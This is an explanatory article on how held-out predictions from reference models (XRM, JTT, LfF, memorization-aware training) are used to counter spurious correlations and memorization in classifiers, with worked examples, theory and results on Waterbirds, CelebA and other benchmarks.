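# Training on held-out mistakes: reweighting and logit shifts against spurious correlations and memorization

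## What are spurious correlations, memorization and held-out predictions?

A spurious correlation is a link between some feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not where people later use the model. A neural network can rely on such a link for most of its training examples and memorize the rest. It then gets every training example right but does badly on new cases where the link doesn't hold. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of networks built during the COVID-19 pandemic to detect the disease in chest x-rays, which relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

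One family of remedies tests whether a model that was not trained on each training example predicts it correctly. These methods then use the result to set the example's weight in training, or to shift the scores that the model being trained assigns to it.

### Classifiers and ordinary training

Bayat and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, here "cow" and "camel". For each photograph the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

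p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 2 for cow and 0 for camel. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 88% for cow and 12% for camel. Adding the same number to both logits wouldn't change the probabilities, since they depend only on the difference between the logits.

Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the animal is a cow, the loss here is 0.13. If it is a camel, the loss is 2.13. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is simply the formal name for ordinary training, adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

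minimize (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th photograph and yᵢ is its label. In practice, people often add a small penalty on large weights. The formula counts every photograph equally and doesn't depend on which part of the picture the model used. ERM also assumes that later data come from the same distribution as the training data, an assumption that a spurious correlation violates.

### Groups, and how an average can hide one

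In this example, the pixels that show the animal are the core feature, because their link to the label holds everywhere, and the background is the spurious feature. Each photograph also has example-specific features, which are details that occur in no other photograph, such as a certain arrangement of pebbles or a smudge on the lens. They carry no information about cows or camels in general, but a large enough network can use them to recognize that photograph.

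A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so there are four groups here. Cows on grass and camels on sand follow the correlation and are the majority examples. Cows on sand and camels on grass break it and are the minority examples. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 1,000 photographs, 95% of them majority examples. One classifier uses only the background. The other uses only the animal and is correct on 92% of the photographs in every group.

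| Group | Photographs | Correct, by background | Correct, by animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

The background classifier has the higher average accuracy, although it gets every minority example wrong. On a test set with both animals spread evenly over both backgrounds, its accuracy would drop to 50%, while the other classifier's would stay at 92%.

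Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst, exposes the difference: 0% against 92%. It also works as a guarantee of sorts. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. As Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out, this covers even the extreme case in which all the test examples come from a single group. (The guarantee assumes that only the proportions of the groups change, and not what the examples within each group look like.)

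### The four standard benchmarks

Most of the experiments in this field use the same four datasets, two of images and two of text.

Waterbirds is the dataset closest to the cows and camels example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The spurious attribute is the background, which is either water or land and matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024) lists the other three groups as 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 3,498 landbirds on land.

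Some papers on Waterbirds appear to swap the words "land" and "water" when they describe its groups. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) gives the largest group, 73% of the images, as waterbirds on water and the smallest, 1%, as landbirds on water. The table of group sizes in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) has the same swap. The percentages fit the counts above once the two words are switched back, and Sagawa and colleagues are the better authority on the dataset's contents because they built it.

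CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, with 162,770 in the training set. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. According to Idrissi and colleagues, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so non-blond women are common (71,629 images) and only blond men are rare (1,387).

MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", since 76% of the pairs with one of these words are contradictions. Only about 7% of all pairs have one, so the shortcut helps with far fewer examples than the background does in Waterbirds. The three labels, each with or without one of these words, give six groups. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs,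 in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains one of the words.

CivilComments is a dataset of online forum comments, 269,038 of them for training, and the task is to flag the toxic ones. The spurious attribute is a mention of a demographic identity. Comments that mention one are toxic about twice as often as the others (16% against 8%), so a classifier can learn to flag harmless comments because they mention, say, a religion. The usual evaluation comes from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), which splits the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic. The resulting 16 groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

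Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks with ERM on the first three of these datasets, starting from pretrained models. All the networks got at least 99.9% of the training examples right even in their worst group. On test data the picture was different:

| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

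The failure barely lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds, for the same reason as in the made-up example. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set. A network could misclassify every one of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

### Memorization

How did networks that handle the rare groups so badly get nearly all of their rare training examples right? The likely answer is that they memorized many of them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave that word what may be its first formal definition for labels, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turned the definition into experiments. The idea is to train with the example, train again without it, and compare:

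mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h comes from training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h comes from training on S without example i]

A is the training algorithm, S is the training set and h is the resulting model. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the network's random starting weights. Suppose the training set includes a photograph of a cow on sand, and all 100 training runs produce a model that labels it correctly. When the photograph is removed, only 10 of 100 runs do. Its memorization score is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90. For a photograph of a cow on grass, the two figures might be 1.00 and 0.99, which gives a score of 0.01. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

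The score is also called self-influence, because the same subtraction measures the influence of one training example on the prediction for any other, and here the two examples are the same. Bayat and colleagues use a slightly different version, which measures the drop in the probability that the model gives to the correct label rather than in how often its top choice is correct.

A low score doesn't mean the model has learned the right rule. The cow on grass scores 0.01 whether the model recognizes cows or only grass, because either rule gets the photograph right even if the model hasn't trained on it. The score identifies exceptions to whatever rule the model has learned, even a bad one.

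Memorization in this sense is common in ordinary datasets too. Feldman and Zhang estimated memorization scores for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. These were a mix of unusual but valid pictures, outliers and mislabelled pictures. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing equally many examples at random lowered it by 2.6, so the memorized examples were useful on the whole.

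That agrees with Feldman's theory. Real data have a long tail of rare kinds of example, and if a kind appears only once in the training set, a learning algorithm can infer its label only from that example. The algorithm cannot distinguish an outlier from the only training example of a kind that will appear again, so in Feldman's model the safe course is to memorize both. In one worked case, with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that does not fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible algorithm.

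This argument against discouraging memorization applies only to labels that a model cannot predict from the rest of the data. A photograph of a cow on sand is not such a case, because hundreds of other photographs show cows. A model that relied on the animal would label this one correctly without having seen it. The label needs memorizing only because the model relies on the background.

### Held-out predictions

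Training accuracy cannot reveal any of this. Feldman cites the extreme case, in which researchers replaced all the ImageNet labels with random ones, and the same kind of network that does well on the real labels still reached over 90% training accuracy. The random labels followed no rule, so the network must have memorized them, and it could do no better than chance on new images with random labels.

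A less drastic version of the same thing can happen with cows and camels. One network identifies the animal, while another uses the background for the majority examples and memorizes incidental details, such as pebbles and smudges, for the rest. Both score 100% in training. Given a new image of a cow on sand, the second network has no memorized detail to use, so it relies on the background and predicts "camel".

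A held-out prediction is a model's prediction for an example that was not in its training data. Memorized details don't help with such an example, so a correct answer has to come from some rule or a lucky guess. Average accuracy on held-out examples can still be high when a model relies on a spurious correlation. If the held-out photographs have the same 95-to-5 mixture as the training set, a network that relies on the background gets about 95% of them right. Detecting the problem requires either breaking the results down by group, which means somebody has to label the backgrounds, or looking at which individual examples the model gets wrong. Here, those are the cows on sand and the camels on grass. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore treat a mistake on a held-out example as evidence that the example belongs to a minority group. This evidence is not conclusive, because a photograph of a cow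 with the label "camel" would produce the same mistake.

Held-out predictions and memorization scores give nearly the same information. When a network fits every training example, the first term of Feldman's formula is 1, so the score is one minus the chance that a model trained without the example gets it right. Feldman and Zhang make the same observation about their estimates. Feldman also shows that, averaged over possible training sets, the mean memorization score equals the gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy therefore has a mean score of roughly 0.2.

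Feldman and Zhang calculate that computing the scores directly, by leaving out one example at a time, would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples, so practical methods approximate them. Cross-risk minimization (XRM), Pezeshki and colleagues' method, trains two networks on two halves of the data, so that each example is new to one of them.

Developers normally use held-out performance only to tune settings and choose among finished models. Bayat and colleagues propose using it to guide training itself. Their method, memorization-aware training (MAT), uses held-out predictions to shift the logits so that the examples a model would otherwise have to memorize count for more.

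## Why can memorizing the exceptions keep a model from learning the right feature?

The cows on sand and the camels on grass are the only training photographs where relying on the animal works better than relying on the background. Once a network has memorized them, it gives their labels a probability close to 100%, so changing its weights can hardly reduce their loss. Bayat and colleagues use a small mathematical model to argue that this is how memorization keeps the network from learning to rely on the animal.

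### A model with three kinds of feature

Each example has a label y, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and a background a, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The background agrees with the label with probability ρ. In the test data ρ is 0.5, so the background carries no information there. The input has three parts:

x = (x_y, γx_a, ε)

- x_y is the core feature, which equals y plus some random noise.
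- x_a is the spurious feature, which equals a plus some random noise. The model multiplies it by a number γ.
- ε is a list of d example-specific features, the pebbles and smudges. Each is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ_ε².

The factor γ makes the background easier to learn. With γ = 5, a given weight on the background changes the model's output five times as much as the same weight on the animal.

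Bayat and colleagues ran a simulation with γ = 5 and ρ = 0.9 in the training set. Without example-specific features, the model first learned the background and got the majority examples right. It then shifted its weight to the core feature to fit the minority examples, and reached perfect test accuracy on both groups. With example-specific features, the model again learned the background first, then fitted the minority examples through their noise. Its training loss reached zero, but it still failed on new minority examples. The same thing happened in a version with two spurious features, where accuracy on the smallest group was no better than guessing.

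### What happens to the gradient

To see why the noise makes such a difference, suppose the classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results into one score, and a positive score means "cow". Under the cross-entropy loss, each training example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. An example pulls at half strength when that probability is 50%, and hardly at all when it is 1%.

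All the weights start at zero, so each example's gradient is scaled by 0.5. Every example moves the animal weight in the same direction, so that weight grows at a rate of 0.5. For the background weight, 90% of the examples move it one way and 10% the other, and each effect is five times as large, so it grows at a rate of 0.5 × 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2. The score multiplies the background weight by 5 again, so the background's contribution to the score grows 20 times as fast as the animal's.

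Soon the model gives a typical photo of a cow on grass a 98% probability of being a cow, so the gradient of that photo's loss with respect to the logit is only 2% of its maximum. The model gives a cow on sand a 98% probability of being a camel, so the gradient for that photo is 98% of the maximum.

If there are no example-specific features, the model can reduce its loss on the cow on sand only by putting more weight on the animal or less on the background. The exceptions keep shifting the weights this way until the animal outweighs the background.

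If there are example-specific features, the cow on sand also pulls on the weights for its own noise. This raises the photograph's score by an amount proportional to dσ_ε², the squared length of its noise vector. When d is large, the noise vectors of two photographs are nearly at right angles, so the change has almost no effect on other photographs. The model soon gives the cow on sand a 99% probability of being a cow, and the photograph's pull on the weight for the animal feature drops to 1%.

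The noise doesn't always win this race. All k exceptions push the animal's weight in the same direction, so together they raise each other's scores by about k through the core feature, while each raises its own by dσ_ε² through its noise. With 100 exceptions and dσ_ε² = 1,000, the noise is ten times faster. With 10,000 exceptions it would be ten times slower. (The exceptions also push the weight on the background down, but the majority examples push it back up as soon as their own loss rises.)

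### The theorem

Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier that ERM trains on n examples, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the size of the weights w. In the limit the classifier gets every training example right. Its predictions ŷ on new examples depend on the noise:

- If σ_ε → 0, they follow the label: P(ŷ(x) = y) → 1.
- If σ_ε stays above zero, they follow the background: P(ŷ(x) = a) → 1.

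In the second case the classifier gets every new majority example right and every new minority example wrong. The theorem has several conditions, the last two of which apply only to the second case:

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| λ → 0 | The penalty fades, so the classifier can fit every training example. |
| n → ∞ and λ√n → ∞ | The penalty fades slowly enough that noise memorized in training has little effect on new examples. |
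| ρ > 0.501 in training | The background agrees with the label more often than not. |
| d ≫ log n | The noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles. |
| γ ≫ σ_ε√(d/m), where m = ρn is the number of majority examples | The classifier learns the background faster than anything else, and fits the majority examples through it rather than through their noise. |

The result covers only linear models in a limit, and its proof treats the core and spurious features as noise-free. It requires the number of noise features, d, to grow faster than log n, and this condition also looks too weak. Setting d to (log n)² would satisfy it, but with 10,000 training examples that gives only about 85 noise features. If 1,000 of the examples are exceptions, a linear classifier cannot fit them all through 85 noise features alone. To get them all right, it would have to use the animal. The number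 of noise features needs to grow with the number of exceptions.

### Sagawa and colleagues: memorizing as few examples as possible

Bayat and colleagues built their model from two earlier ones, each with its own explanation. The first comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), who include some of the researchers who made Waterbirds. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, they studied what happens as a model becomes overparameterized, meaning that it grows past the size at which it can fit all its training data. For CelebA they trained a standard image network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the features from a fixed, pretrained network. They also simulated data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority.

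| Dataset | Worst-group test accuracy, best small model | Worst-group test accuracy, models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Simulated | 71.5% | about 45% |

Average accuracy, by contrast, improved with size. These models all trained on a reweighted loss, in which every group counts equally. The experiments show that a small model can benefit from reweighting, but that a model large enough to memorize the minority loses most of the benefit. They don't show that bigger models do worse under plain ERM, since worst-group accuracy there was poor at every size.

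Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the number of examples each solution has to memorize. In their simulation, the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one, so a model that uses the core feature gets many examples wrong in every group and has to memorize them all, while a model that uses the spurious feature only has to memorize the minority examples. Memorizing an example in their linear model takes extra weight on its noise. Training favours the solution with the smallest weights, which is therefore the one that uses the spurious feature.

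A proof shows that with enough noise features, the error in the worst group is at least 2/3, while with none it is below 1/4. The proof requires a majority of at least 99.95%, a far greater imbalance than in Waterbirds, but the simulation suggests the same effect under milder conditions. When the groups were the same size, or when noise replaced the spurious feature, larger models did better on the worst group too.

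The explanation also suggested discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size, so that relying on the core feature requires less memorization. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data, and a large network trained on that subset reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy.

A noisy core feature also means that the background helps with prediction, as long as new data resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on data from the training distribution. With cows and camels, by contrast, the animal determines the label, so the grass adds no information once the animal is visible.

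### Puli and colleagues: large margins

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so a model could reach zero loss without using the spurious feature or memorizing anything. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features. The spurious feature was scaled up by a factor of 10 and agreed with the label in 90% of the training data but only 10% of the test data. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data, when the loss was around 10⁻⁹. The model got about 90% of new majority examples right and about 30% of new minority examples.

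Puli and colleagues attribute the problem to margins. An example's margin is how far the logit of its correct class exceeds the highest other logit. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the margins even after a linear model has fitted every example. Earlier work had proved that this leads to the classifier with the smallest possible weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

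A small calculation shows why that classifier can favour the background. It uses γ = 5, 100 exceptions, and noise vectors at right angles to each other, each with a squared length of 1,000. We measure the size of the weights by the sum of their squares.

- Using only the animal takes a weight of 1, for a total of 1.
- Using the background takes a weight of only 0.2, because γ multiplies it by 5, and this adds 0.04. Each exception now has a margin of −1 and needs another 2 from its noise, which adds 2²/1,000 = 0.004. For 100 exceptions that is 0.4, and the total is 0.44.

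So using the background and memorizing the exceptions requires a smaller squared weight norm than using the animal alone. The solution with the smallest norm uses both features and some memorization, with the background still counting twice as much as the animal. If the noise vectors had a squared length of only 100, memorization would require ten times the squared norm, and the model would favor the animal.

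A theorem by Puli and colleagues generalizes this. When the number of examples n is large, the largest-margin classifier will, with high probability, rely more on the spurious feature than on the core one if three conditions hold: the k exceptions are fewer than a tenth of the examples, the number of features d is at least a constant times k log(3n), and the scale of the spurious feature is above a constant times √(d/k). Bayat and colleagues use this theorem for the last step of their own proof, but their stated conditions omit the factor k and the one-tenth limit, so it is safer to read their result with the stricter conditions.

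### Where the three accounts differ

In all three accounts, the model ends up using the spurious feature for the majority and noise for the rest, and it needs room to memorize. It needs enough room for the exceptions, not for the whole training set. Puli and colleagues emphasize that the failure can occur without overparameterization, but their simulation still has 300 features for roughly 100 exceptions, so their result need not contradict Sagawa and colleagues.

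The accounts differ on why training ends up in that state. The number of examples a model must memorize cannot explain the failure when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, because a model using that feature would not need to memorize any. In that case, the failure must come from the scale of the spurious feature, which makes the background easy to use.

In the margin account, training for longer wouldn't fix the problem, because the classifier that training slowly approaches itself relies on the background. Bayat and colleagues write that memorization drives the loss to zero too early and stops learning. If that were the whole problem, a very long training run might eventually fix it. The 50,000 passes fit the margin account better. So does the theorem by Bayat and colleagues, which describes the weights that minimize the loss rather than how quickly training reaches them. It is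 probably best to use the fading gradient to describe how a model comes to rely on the background, and margins to explain why it continues to do so.

Puli and colleagues tested their explanation with four losses that penalize margins above a certain size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% under ERM to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on CivilComments. Every loss beat ERM on every dataset, but these are averages over only two training runs, and on CelebA, changing just the learning rate and the weight penalty moved ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The results support the margin explanation but do not rule out the others, because penalizing large margins also keeps the majority examples from dropping out of the gradient.

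### Looking for memorization in real networks

If networks memorize the exceptions, it should leave some trace inside them. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for this trace in a ResNet-50, a common image network, that they had trained on Waterbirds with ERM. They zeroed one to three of its channels, choosing those with the largest weights or gradients, and measured the change in training accuracy. Accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups and by at most 2.15 in the majority groups. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if the channels stored details of particular training images.

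But this network had not memorized most of its exceptions:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

The gap of 12 to 13 points in the minority groups is consistent with some memorization. But the network got more than half of the landbirds on water wrong even in training. Memorization cannot explain those errors, because the images still had a high loss and were still affecting the weight updates. A simpler explanation for part of the channel result is that a network is less sure about minority images, so almost any disturbance changes more of its answers on them.

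You and colleagues then fine-tuned networks to produce similar internal features with and without the most important 0.01% of their neurons. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA with the ResNet-50, and by 23.8 and 9.5 with a small vision transformer, another type of image network. But the fine-tuning also changed the loss function and, by the researchers' description, put more emphasis on badly predicted examples, which alone could account for some of the improvement.

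In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect tumours in prostate tissue from 14 patients. They had two images of each piece of tissue, one in infrared and one in ordinary colour after staining, cut into 9,639 tiles. They repeated the experiment with 15 random splits, keeping the training and test patients separate in each. The infrared images contain more chemical information, yet networks trained on them reached 76.4% test accuracy, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on the stained images. Networks trained on artificial stained images generated from the infrared ones reached 83.2%, so the infrared images did contain the useful information.

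The infrared networks had learned little beyond the overall infrared "colour" of a tile. Reducing each tile to its average colour lowered their test accuracy by less than half a point, but lowered that of the other networks by more than 20 points. Colour alone is enough to classify most infrared tiles, and Oh and colleagues argue that this left little pressure to learn the shapes and textures of the tissue. So far, this resembles the cows and camels example.

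Memorization was estimated as the drop in accuracy on the hardest 5% of the training tiles when the networks were retrained without them. Both kinds of network had memorized some of these tiles, but the networks trained on stained images had memorized more, by 4.9 points, even though they generalized better.

This doesn't refute the theorem, since the networks had not reached zero training loss and the infrared colour is a partly valid clue to cancer, unlike a patch of grass. The measurement is also rough, because removing hundreds of hard tiles at once can take away a rule that they share, and the resulting drop in accuracy would count as memorization. Still, the result suggests that an easy feature can keep a model from learning a better one simply by being right most of the time, even with little memorization.

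## How is a training example scored by a model that has not seen it?

Leaving out one example at a time takes too many training runs. Because training is random, Feldman and Zhang would need roughly 1/σ² runs per example to get a memorization score with a standard error of σ. A standard error of 0.1 would take about 100 runs per example, or five million runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples.

They avoided this by leaving out many examples at once. Each network trained on a random 70% of the data and supplied held-out predictions for the other 30%. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, so about 1,400 trained on any given picture and about 600 did not. The picture's score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on it. The number of runs no longer depends on the size of the dataset, and by Feldman and Zhang's error bound, 2,000 runs keep the typical error below 0.05. That works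 for a study of memorization, but it takes far too much computation as a preliminary step in training a single classifier.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a variant that needs less compute. They trained a whole network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. The resulting scores did not detect memorized examples at all, apparently because most of the memorization happens in the lower layers, which had already trained on every example. Holding out an example therefore works only if every layer that learns from the dataset is trained without it.

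A method that only has to find the exceptions can use much rougher scores. One held-out prediction per example may be enough, and two networks trained on different halves of the data can provide it. XRM uses two such networks as reference models, which are auxiliary networks whose predictions are later used to set the weights or logit shifts for the real classifier.

### XRM step by step

XRM assigns each training example at random to one of two networks, twin A or twin B. Each twin trains on its own half and makes predictions for both halves, so every example gets one prediction from a network that trained on it and one from a network that did not. Pezeshki and colleagues recommend giving the twins the same architecture as the final classifier, so that they learn the shortcuts that kind of network tends to learn. The procedure takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

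In the image experiments, each twin is a pretrained network with fixed weights, plus a last layer that XRM trains. Feldman and Zhang's failed variant also trained only the last layer, but XRM's fixed layers were trained on a different collection of images, so they contain no memorized details of the training set.

Each training step has two parts. First, both twins update their weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on their own halves, with every class counting equally however many examples it has. Then XRM compares each example's label with its held-out prediction and changes some of the labels. If the held-out prediction gives its top class a probability of p, that class replaces the label with probability

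P(flip) = (p − 1/K) × K/(K − 1)

where K is the number of classes. Suppose a photograph of a cow on sand is in A's half, and B, which has not trained on it, gives "camel" a probability of 90%. With two classes, the chance of a flip is (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.8. If B gave "camel" only 60%, the chance would be 0.2. In a task with three classes, a 90% prediction leads to a flip with probability 0.85.

The formula subtracts 1/K because an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 1/K. Its mistakes are random and provide no information about shortcuts, so they should not change the labels. A flip has no effect when the top class already matches the label. XRM can also undo a flip if the held-out prediction later switches back to the original class.

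### Why XRM makes the twins worse

Corrupting the labels is meant to make the twins misclassify more of the minority examples. ERM reaches a worst-group accuracy of about 62% on Waterbirds, and Pezeshki and colleagues infer that twins trained that way would classify roughly half of the minority examples correctly. A search for mistakes would miss that half. The ideal twin would use only the background, so it would get all the majority examples right and all the minority examples wrong.

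Label flipping pushes the twins in that direction. Once the cow on sand is labelled "camel", a photograph that used to push twin A's weight towards the animal pushes it towards the background instead. Twin A then makes more confident mistakes on the cows on sand in B's half, so more of those labels flip, which makes B worse. This continues until the labels describe the background rather than the animal. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the process to an echo chamber.

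Flipping also removes most of the need for memorization. Once a cow on sand is relabeled "camel", it is no longer an exception to the shortcut, so the network can fit it without using the pebbles. This is probably part of why XRM can train until the twins converge.

On Waterbirds, the number of flips levelled off during training, and almost all of them fell on the two smallest groups. A test on artificial images shows more directly what the twins learn. Each image had a handwritten digit in its top half and a coat or a dress in its bottom half. The task was to recognize the garment, but the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits, XRM's logits hardly varied from one image to the next, so XRM had relied almost entirely on the digit. An ERM network's logits still varied somewhat, so it had also learned something about the garments.

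Pezeshki and colleagues also removed each component of XRM in turn and found that the method needs both holding out and label flipping. They report this in one sentence without numbers, so the size of each contribution is unknown. The result is plausible, because without holding out, a network can memorize the exceptions and make no mistakes on them, and without flipping, it still classifies many of them correctly.

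XRM's held-out predictions come from networks trained on flipped labels, so they exaggerate how badly ordinary training would do on a minority example. Bayat and colleagues define the held-out probabilities in their theory using an ERM model, but in practice MAT takes them from XRM. XRM's probabilities are better read as a measure of how strongly the shortcut contradicts the label than as an estimate of memorization.

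### Choosing the settings and marking the exceptions

XRM selects the twins' learning rate, weight penalty and other settings by counting how many labels differ from the originals at the end of training and keeping the settings with the highest count. Accuracy on validation data, the usual criterion, would favour the wrong twins, because the aim is to make them rely on the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues try ten random combinations and discard any in which the twins misclassify an entire class, since such a run flips many labels without finding a shortcut.

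On Waterbirds, the share of flipped labels correlated strongly with the final classifier's worst-group accuracy. Pezeshki and colleagues also trained XRM with a grid of learning rates and weight penalties. The settings with the most flips led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy, and quite different settings came close, so the choice does not have to be exact on this dataset. But choosing settings by the number of flips assumes that confident held-out mistakes come from a shortcut, and they can have other causes, such as wrong labels.

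The last step is the cross-mistake rule:

e(x, y) = 1 if twin A or twin B predicts a class other than y, and 0 otherwise

Each training example is new to one of the twins, and each validation example is new to both, so the rule can mark both sets. Combined with the label, the mark gives two groups per class. With cows and camels, the hope is that the cows with a mark are the cows on sand. (The rule has to use the original labels. The sample code in the paper overwrites them during flipping and then applies the rule to the altered ones, so anyone who copies it should save the originals first.)

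These groups don't always match the categories a person would choose. Pezeshki and colleagues tried XRM on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They left out the photographs and pooled the other three styles. For houses, the marks separated paintings from sketches almost perfectly, but for dogs, XRM put every image in the same group. The groups were still useful for training. A method that looks for features common to all groups reached 77.3% accuracy on its worst style with XRM's groups and 77.7% with the true styles, but only 71.6% with random groups. The marks identify examples that are hard for the twins. On Waterbirds, these are mostly birds on the wrong background, but on other data they may not fit any named category.

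### Mistakes on examples that the model trained on

Before XRM, the common approach was to look for a network's mistakes on its own training data. A network that has memorized all of that data makes no mistakes on it, so these methods have to collect the mistakes earlier in training.

The simplest method is *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). It trains a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, or passes through the data, and lists the training examples that the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network, giving those examples more weight.

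On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the smallest group, but these made up only 19.1% of the list. Liu and colleagues' group figures imply that about half of the listed images were waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues suspect the network got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the training images. XRM's class-balanced loss should reduce that problem.

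The extra waterbirds helped. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every listed image with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. The list's value to JTT therefore depends on how many examples it includes from each group and hardly at all on which ones.

Learning from failure (LfF) trains its two networks side by side. It builds on an experiment in *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour nearly always matched the digit. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on the majority examples soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on the minority examples rose before falling. When the task was to name the colour, the two losses were almost the same throughout, and the correlation did no harm.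 A network thus learns the shortcut first only if the shortcut is easier than the task.

LfF strengthens this tendency in one of its networks by replacing cross-entropy with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The exceptions therefore have little effect, and the network relies on the shortcut for longer.

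The other network is the one that Nam and colleagues want to use in the end. It weights each example by its relative difficulty:

W = (loss of the biased network) / (loss of the biased network + loss of the main network)

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a cow on sand a probability of 5%, and the main network gives it 50%. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a cow on grass, if the two probabilities are 99% and 90%, the weight is 0.09.

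### How much depends on when training stops

If training of JTT's first network stops too early, the network hasn't learned the shortcut properly, and its mistakes are spread across all the groups. If training runs too long, the network has memorized many of the exceptions and no longer misclassifies them. Liu and colleagues varied the stopping point on Waterbirds between 20 and 100 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range.

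To find that range, they used a validation set with group labels. Without such labels, a developer might choose the settings with the best average accuracy instead, and the results are much worse:

| Method and dataset | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen by worst group | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen by average |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| LfF, Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
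| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF, CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |

These drops reflect all the settings together, including the learning rate and the weight penalty, and not just the stopping point.

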